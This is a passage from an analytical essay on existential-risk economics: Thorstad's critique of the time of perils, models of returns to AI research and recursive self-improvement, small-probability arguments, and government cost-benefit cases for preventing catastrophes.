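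Progress on the third version, which the foundation released in March 2026, has also been fast. The best score at release was about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with memory-management features designed by OpenAI, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These results count against the expectation that AI would stall in 2024. But they cannot show a thousandfold growth in intelligence, because no score can exceed 100%.

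Hardware trends partly support Thorstad. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the total computing power of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, much faster than Moore's law. Companies achieved this with enormous investment, so limits on transistor size have not yet held AI back, but progress still depends on rapidly growing inputs.

### When do returns to research cause an explosion?

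A reader of Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper argued that AI progress could accelerate even if each improvement was harder than the last, as long as the amount of research AI systems do grew faster than the difficulty. For example, if each doubling of capability takes 50% more work than the one before but also doubles the rate at which AI systems do that work, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, it takes 50% longer.

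Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI software in a 2025 report for Forethought. In the economic model behind it, which Ord sets out, the level of technology A improves at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and the higher β is, the faster ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth rate falls over time.

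Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research. With a fixed amount of computing power C, the amount of AI labour is L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent on A is greater than 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β, called the *return to research*, is the number of times efficiency doubles, in steady growth, for each doubling of research effort. Growth therefore accelerates if the return is greater than 1.

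By this measure, Thorstad's best example of declining research productivity, semiconductors, had a return far above the threshold. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about four times and chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so the return was about 5, even though ideas became much harder to find. This doesn't mean that AI could set off an explosion in hardware, since better chips also require new factories and equipment, which take years to build.

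The model also describes growth in the number of AI researchers rather than in their intelligence. Ord calls this a labour explosion and considers it a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How close is AI to the threshold?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether AI progress could now accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power. They did not assume that AI already does all the research. For progress to sustain its own acceleration in their model, the product of three quantities must be greater than 1:

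- the return to research;
- the percentage rise in research effort for each 1% rise in AI capability;
- the percentage rise in AI capability for each 1% rise in software efficiency.

They took the return to research to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to this index. For the process to continue, those seven points must make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

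They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher on the index than Anthropic's first model available with a coding agent. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over those 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that would be a gain of only about 2 to 4% per point.

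But the threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software improves. The table shows the results of applying their formula to each estimate, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
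| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (whole development process) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (whole development process) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate and engineers' reports are accurate, AI has already passed the threshold, but under the middle estimates it has not. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, and a METR research note (2026) describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. METR could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

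The gain per point has probably been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so AI could pass the threshold later even if it hasn't yet.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider model, which includes the extra research that a growing economy can pay for, and gets more dramatic results. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The simulation assumes this level of automation, so it isn't evidence that automation will reach that level.

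### Bottlenecks

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on work other than final training runs. If a million AI researchers had to share today's chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments, or run them on smaller models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this substitution using 2014 to 2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

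Software progress may depend on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements help large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would do nothing until companies had enough chips to use them, and progress would stall if the supply of chips stopped growing. Companies may struggle to keep adding computing power. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

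AI may also improve only some parts of its own software. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's running cost, and AI learns to make one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, but further improvements to that process can barely reduce it. This is another example of Thorstad's bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that such effects will make AI progress come in spurts.

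Ord adds a limit that most economic models leave out. He calls the time it takes to design, train and test a new system the *generation time*. If it never falls below some minimum, intelligence can't become infinite in finite time, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. He expects growth to speed up as AI takes over more of the work, hold steady at a faster rate once generations can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

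This makes Bostrom's hyperbola unrealistic as a long-term forecast, but the singularity hypothesis doesn't require infinite intelligence. AI could still become a thousand times as capable as humans before growth levelled off. Ord also warns that no measurement over a limited period can show whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because returns may rise or fall later.

### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

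AI companies report that their systems now do a substantial share of their research. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic notes in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make the ratings.

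Other figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as Cunningham and colleagues report, found that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also compared researchers' and models' choices during AI research, and found that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

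Most of these numbers measure activity. An engineer can write eight times as much code without making AI progress eight times as fast, especially if the code is longer than it needs to be or the hard decisions take as long as before.

Measured progress in AI capabilities sped up in 2024 and then continued at a steady pace, whereas an intelligence explosion would make it keep speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the group's capabilities index had risen almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year. Epoch AI's September 2026 data show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index could miss a recent change, because the systems that AI is now helping to build may not have been released yet.

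METR tested AI agents on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% took about 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already improved many times and let each spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that can pick only low-hanging apples.

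If that comparison holds, AI could bring quick gains at first and much smaller ones later. But a better model may find improvements that earlier models couldn't, so the outcome depends on whether new models arrive faster than the easy improvements run out.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI that helps with research from AI systems that reliably generate, test and carry out successive improvements with little human direction. Companies have shown that AI can help with research, but they have not shown this kind of sustained self-improvement. The process could still include people, since self-improvement doesn't require a single program to rewrite its own code.

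The GovAI paper, from September 2026, takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously. Its authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper points out that only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, and that fully automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more. It cites preliminary evidence that this could radically accelerate progress, despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

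Researchers calling for state control before a possible "intelligence explosion" accept that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent it, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

Forecasts vary just as widely. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of *effective compute*, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

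### Three claims about AI progress

There is strong evidence that AI is speeding up some AI research. Its overall effect on progress is much less certain, since many of the figures come from companies describing their own products. None of the evidence shows that the effect is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

The claim that AI will become superintelligent within a few centuries does not require an intelligence explosion, so Thorstad's objections do less to weaken it. If capability first doubled in one year and each later doubling took 50% longer than the one before, a thousandfold increase would take about 113 years. If each doubling took twice as long as the one before, it would take about 1,000 years, which might be too late. Ord notes that self-improvement might make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve. Thirty years would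 then bring as much progress as three centuries at the human pace.

Recent progress makes growth to superintelligence plausible, but the evidence does not establish that it will happen. The evidence covers only a few years, and much of the improvement is in tasks whose answers computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. Progress could slow or stop well before AI far exceeds humans at nearly everything else.

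The AI route to safety requires AI to become able to keep every existential risk near zero, and the evidence does not show that it will. Higher scores and faster research do not show whether AI could prevent wars or stop someone from releasing an engineered disease. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first in narrow technical tasks than in all areas at once. A superintelligence might solve these problems, but a few years of improvement at writing software cannot show that it would keep people safe for a million years.

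## Is a small chance of lasting safety enough?

Even a small chance of lasting safety could account for most of the expected value of surviving this century, if that safety would make the future long enough. Someone who defends the astronomical value thesis therefore doesn't have to show that risk will *probably* fall. A reader made this reply to Thorstad when he presented his models on the EA Forum in 2022, and it is probably the best answer to his argument.

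### The arithmetic of a small chance

Let p be the probability that risk falls to a very low level after N perilous centuries and then stays there. If risk never falls, the Simple Model applies, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv. The chance of safety adds about

p × f·r(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_SAFE

which is p times the crucial factor in Thorstad's two-period formula.

Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and one in 100 million per century after that. The safe future is worth about 100 million v. For someone certain that safety will come, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.6 million v. If the chance of safety is 1%, the cut is worth about 16,000 v. Even a one in a million chance adds about 1.6 v, which is 16 times what the cut would be worth if risk never fell. So the conclusion might still hold even if there is only a 1% chance that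 all 18 premises on the Rethink Priorities list are true.

The table shows how much the chance of safety adds in other cases.

| Chance that risk falls this far | To 1 in 1,000 per century | To 1 in a million | To 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 16v | 16,000v | 1.6 million v |
| 1% | 0.16v | 160v | 16,000v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0016v | 1.6v | 160v |
| 1 in a million | 0.000016v | 0.016v | 1.6v |

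A small chance of lasting safety helps only if the remaining risk would be extremely low. For example, a one in a million chance of lowering the risk to 0.1% per century has almost no value.

If we are unsure how far risk will fall, the safest possibility matters most, as in Weitzman's argument about discount rates. Suppose we give a 90% chance to a later risk of one in 1,000, a 9% chance to one in a million, and a 1% chance to one in 100 million. The one-in-100-million possibility then provides about 92% of the expected value of the safe future.

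We should also be less confident in bolder claims about safety. If each tenfold improvement in safety is a tenth as likely as the one before, every level of safety contributes equally to the expected value. If each is half as likely, the highest levels contribute the most, and the expected value keeps growing until we reach some physical limit on how long civilisation can last. Whether a small chance of lasting safety is enough therefore depends on how fast our credence falls at levels of safety that nobody has experienced.

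The formula also assumes that worlds we rescue from catastrophe are as likely to reach safety as other worlds. A civilisation that only just avoided destroying itself may be worse than average at avoiding the next disaster.

### Thorstad's answer

Thorstad agreed that, under many assumptions, reducing existential risk has astronomical value if there is a one in a million chance that a strong version of the hypothesis is true, in which the period of peril is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He then made four points in reply.

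Thorstad said that critics of longtermism should not expect a single objection to defeat it. Suppose the best longtermist project looks 10¹⁵ times better than the best project for people alive today. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that a reasonable aversion to risk could count against longtermism, but Thorstad doubted that risk aversion alone should outweigh a factor that large. He preferred to use several objections, each removing a few of the 15 zeroes. A credence of one in 100,000 in the time of perils removes five. Doubts about the moral theory might remove another, and the possibility that the future will be bad might remove one more. He suggested that uncertainty about the time of perils could remove between three and ten zeroes, leaving a smaller advantage for other objections to overcome.

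This method is sensible, but the result depends on how large the value was before the corrections. In the example above, certainty of safety makes the cut in risk about 16 million times as valuable as it would be under constant risk. A one in a million chance of safety and two further tenfold corrections would reduce the added value to 0.016v, which is less than the cut is worth with no chance of safety. If later centuries were a million times better than this one, the same corrections would leave 16,000v.

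It is also easy to remove too many zeroes by counting overlapping doubts twice, as in the calculation with 18 premises. Someone with a 10% credence that future lives matter should remove one zero, however many arguments they know against counting future lives. The possibility of a bad future instead subtracts from the expected value. If good and bad futures are equally large, a 55% chance of a good one leaves a tenth of the original value, and a 50% chance leaves nothing.

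Thorstad next argued that a permanent fall in risk is worth far more than one interrupted by occasional returns to today's level or worse. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), he calculates that a 10% risk in one generation does as much damage as a one-in-a-million risk in each of 100,000 generations.

He is right, and this affects which arguments can support the small chance. He noted that a permanent fall in risk is harder to defend without superintelligent AI, since today's dangerous technologies are unlikely to be the last and today's reckless leaders will have successors. If someone gives the hypothesis a 1% chance, but only a hundredth of that is for permanent safety, the relevant credence is one in 10,000. With a later risk of one in 100 million, that still adds 160v.

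Thorstad may have conceded too much. His example of "great news for the longtermist" was a one in 100,000 chance that risk would fall by four orders of magnitude within 200 years and never rise again. If risk starts at 20% per century, it would fall to 0.002%. In his two-period model, this chance adds only 0.008v to the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. It is great news only if later centuries are also far more valuable than this one.

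He also thought that even a small probability needs an argument, and that without one the probability should be very small. Few quantities rise, then drop almost to nothing and stay there forever, so he suggested that someone who had heard no reason to expect this pattern might give it a probability below one in a million, or even one in a billion.

This is a fair demand, but it matters less once there are arguments to assess. Evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false would raise a credence of one in a billion to about one in a million. Shulman's list of protections gives specific reasons to expect risk to fall, and the doubts about AI in the previous sections do not justify being 99.9999% sure that those protections will fail. They may justify thinking it very unlikely that risk will fall as far as one in 100 million *and* stay there.

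Another reader thought that one in 100,000, which Thorstad had used as an illustration, was badly miscalibrated. He offered Thorstad a bet at 2,000 to 1 that within ten years Thorstad would consider the hypothesis more likely than not. Someone's present credence should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, so someone who really has a credence of one in 100,000 should expect at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever coming to think the hypothesis more likely than not. They should therefore be happy to take the bet, though many people who name tiny probabilities in an argument would probably hesitate.

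### How many zeroes are there to lose?

*Three mistakes*, the working paper behind Thorstad's later *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that the usual estimates start orders of magnitude too high.

Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He inferred that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that this treats all the risk over those ten million centuries as a single number, the *cumulative risk*, much as Ord's trivial model does. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires a risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century. If the risk starts at 20% per century, Bostrom's apparently tiny change therefore requires cutting it about 100,000-fold and keeping it that low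 for a billion years.

But a small credence in lasting safety can supply the premise about later centuries that Bostrom's calculation lacks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that risk will fall to one in 100 million per century after two perilous centuries. Lowering this century's risk by 1.4 in a million then raises the chance of a billion-year future by 10⁻⁸. If the chance of safety is one in a million, the same gain requires lowering this century's risk by 1.4 percentage points. Thorstad's criticism shows that Bostrom needed a premise about later centuries, but someone who states that premise and defends a credence in it can still use the calculation.

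Thorstad says another common mistake is to ignore *background risk*, the danger from everything a project does not address. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1%. They assumed that without such an extinction, 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years. But preventing biological extinction doesn't secure that future if another danger is likely to end it.

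The table uses their highest estimate of the biological risk, 2% per century. The first three costs are Thorstad's, and the last two use his two-period model to add a small chance of safety. For comparison, he puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life saved.

| Assumption | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| No other existential risks | $0.13 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk cut in every century | $50 |
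| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk cut only in this one | $250 |
| The same, with a 0.1% chance that risk is almost zero after two centuries | $96 |
| The same, with a 1% chance | $15 |

A one in a thousand chance of lasting safety is enough to make this programme competitive with global health, but not at the lowest estimate of biological risk, 1.6 in a million per century. At that estimate, the programme would reduce risk too little to be competitive, costing about $2,000 per year of life saved even if lasting safety were certain.

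Thorstad also objects to assuming that people will fill whatever space they have. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Thirty billion lives of 80 years contain only about three times as much life as this century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth at most 0.06v, even if all later risk disappeared.

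This correction could remove nearly all the zeroes at once. It would not apply if AI systems had moral status and grew in number, and Thorstad notes that digital populations programmed to value expansion may be far more likely than humans to fill the available space. People who rely on that possibility need AI both to make the future safe and to make up most of its population.

### How long would the benefit last?

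Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, compares two ways to spend $1 million. A health programme such as vitamin A supplements would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Pandemic prevention would slightly raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. He puts the increase at 2 in 100 trillion, a deliberately low figure. He assumes that all the work humanity will do in those thousand years could raise the chance by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys about two trillionths of that work.

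The benefit of saving humanity lasts only until a later event makes the rescue irrelevant. Humanity might die out anyway, or, if it had not been saved, another civilisation might have arisen in its place. Tarsney calls these *exogenous nullifying events*, and a 2019 draft of the paper described the underlying worry as one of *weak attractors*. The distant future may matter enormously, but our influence over it may fade faster than its importance grows.

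If q is the increase in the chance of survival and h is the annual rate of nullifying events, the value of the pandemic research is

q × ∫ [v_E + v_S·n(st)]·e^(−ht) dt

Here v_E is the value of life on Earth each year, which Tarsney puts at 6 billion years of healthy life. Each settled star adds v_S, or 300 million. n(st) is the number of stars settlers travelling at speed s have reached after t years, and e^(−ht) is the chance that nothing has nullified the benefit by then. Tarsney holds h constant only after the first thousand years, so the model allows for a time of perils before then.

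If humanity never leaves Earth, the integral is about v_E/h. The research is then worth more than 10,000 years of healthy life only if h is below about 1.2 in 100 million per year. The research is much easier to justify if humanity settles the stars. The table converts the annual thresholds, which come from Thornley's summary and Thorstad's working paper, into risks per century.

| Assumption | Research does more good if the later risk per century is below |
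|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth | 0.00012% |
| Settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light | 1.34% |
| Settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on | 0.145% |
| Humanity stays on Earth, but $1 million lowers risk 5,000 times as much and later life is worth 100 times as much | 45% |

The slower pace of settlement is Thorstad's amendment, which reflects his doubt that settlers would keep expanding without a pause.

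In Tarsney's version with fast settlement, the health programme would do about 50,000 times as much good as the research if risk remained at 20% per century. In the last row, the research would do more good than the health programme even at that level of risk, but only about 2.7 times as much. Cheap and effective projects may therefore be worth funding without a time of perils, but their value would still be far from astronomical.

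Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about all these assumptions. Suppose we give settlement a one in a thousand chance. Suppose also that, if settlement happens, there is a one in a thousand chance that h is at most one in a million per year, and a one in a million chance that structures around an average star support 10²⁵ lives at once. On these numbers, the research has more than 100 billion times the expected value of the health programme.

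If those last two possibilities are independent, the scenario that produces this result has a probability of about one in a trillion. A reviewer told Tarsney that the probability of the most extreme settlement scenario might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thought this was overconfident. The outcome of the calculation depends on which probability is used, and nobody can settle the disagreement with data.

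### When does a small chance become too small?

*Fanaticism* means letting tiny probabilities of vast value decide what we do. In Bostrom's illustration, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet.

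The case for reducing existential risk looks similar if its advocates answer every doubt by imagining a longer future, but less so if they have independent reasons to think lasting safety is possible and estimate its probability before calculating its value.

There is no agreed probability at which fanaticism begins. A 1% chance of safety seems well above any reasonable limit. In the example with two perilous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of determining whether humanity reaches lasting safety. An American has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying on the roads in a given year, and people wear seat belts because of that risk. If the chance of safety is one in a million, the same cut has about a 1 in 60 million chance of doing so. If it is one in a billion or less, the calculation depends on distinctions that people probably can't make.

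These figures are for a programme large enough to remove a tenth of all existential risk. One donor might remove a trillionth, and would have almost no chance of changing the outcome even if lasting safety were certain to follow the time of perils. But a rule against acting on such small chances would also discourage people from joining any effort so large that no one contribution is likely to matter, so a group whose members all followed it might do nothing even when together they could do a great deal.

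In a footnote, Tarsney describes a rule that avoids this problem. It excludes the best and worst possible outcomes if their total probability is below some threshold, and rescales the remaining probabilities. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and the chance of lasting safety is 1%. The safe future is likely enough to count, so even a very small increase in its probability counts too. If the chance of lasting safety is one in a million, humanity's chance of reaching it after two perilous centuries is about 0.64 in a million, which is below the threshold, so the rule excludes it.

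Tarsney's own theory allows people to ignore small probabilities in some cases, depending on how uncertain they are about the rest of the world. He concludes that the theory probably still requires them to prioritise existential risk when doing so maximises expected value, but he considers the case borderline.

### Is the far future necessary?

People who distrust all these calculations may still want governments to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much higher spending, even if future generations do not matter.

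They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, they calculate a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

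They propose a package that includes vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

American agencies value small reductions in the risk of death by what people will pay for them. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, which is enough on its own to justify the cost.

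The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining many worlds that fit our evidence and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package's costs exceed its benefits if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 points. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate. At that reduction, using the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

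This argument does not require a time of perils. People alive today benefit from surviving the next decade whether or not humanity survives the next thousand years. The puzzle about pessimism also disappears, because a higher risk now doesn't reduce the benefit to people who will be dead before most of the later dangers arrive. Someone who rejects the singularity hypothesis can still accept the argument. Even if AI posed no danger, nuclear war and engineered pandemics would still pose a risk of about 8% per century.

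Shulman and Thornley also think the longtermist argument is too demanding a basis for government policy. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept this. They believe that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each further measure has less risk left to remove. One exception is a refuge where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because it would do little for most people alive today. They suggest that governments fund such refuges to the extent that citizens want to pay for them. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

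The result supports substantial spending, but it doesn't show that the spending has astronomical value, or even that it is the best use of a donation. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points would save about 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at a cost of about $80,000 each. That is cheap by the standards of American regulation, but vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. Lowering the risk by 0.5 points would reduce the cost to about $16,000 per life, still about five times the cost with vitamin A.

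Counting future generations narrows the gap even without assuming lasting safety. If the whole 0.1-percentage-point reduction were in existential risk, and that risk stayed at 20% per century forever, the package would be worth 0.005v, or about 4 billion years of life. It would then cost $100 per year of life, the same as Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health programmes. The true cost per year of life would be higher, because many of the catastrophes that Shulman and Thornley count would leave survivors who could rebuild.
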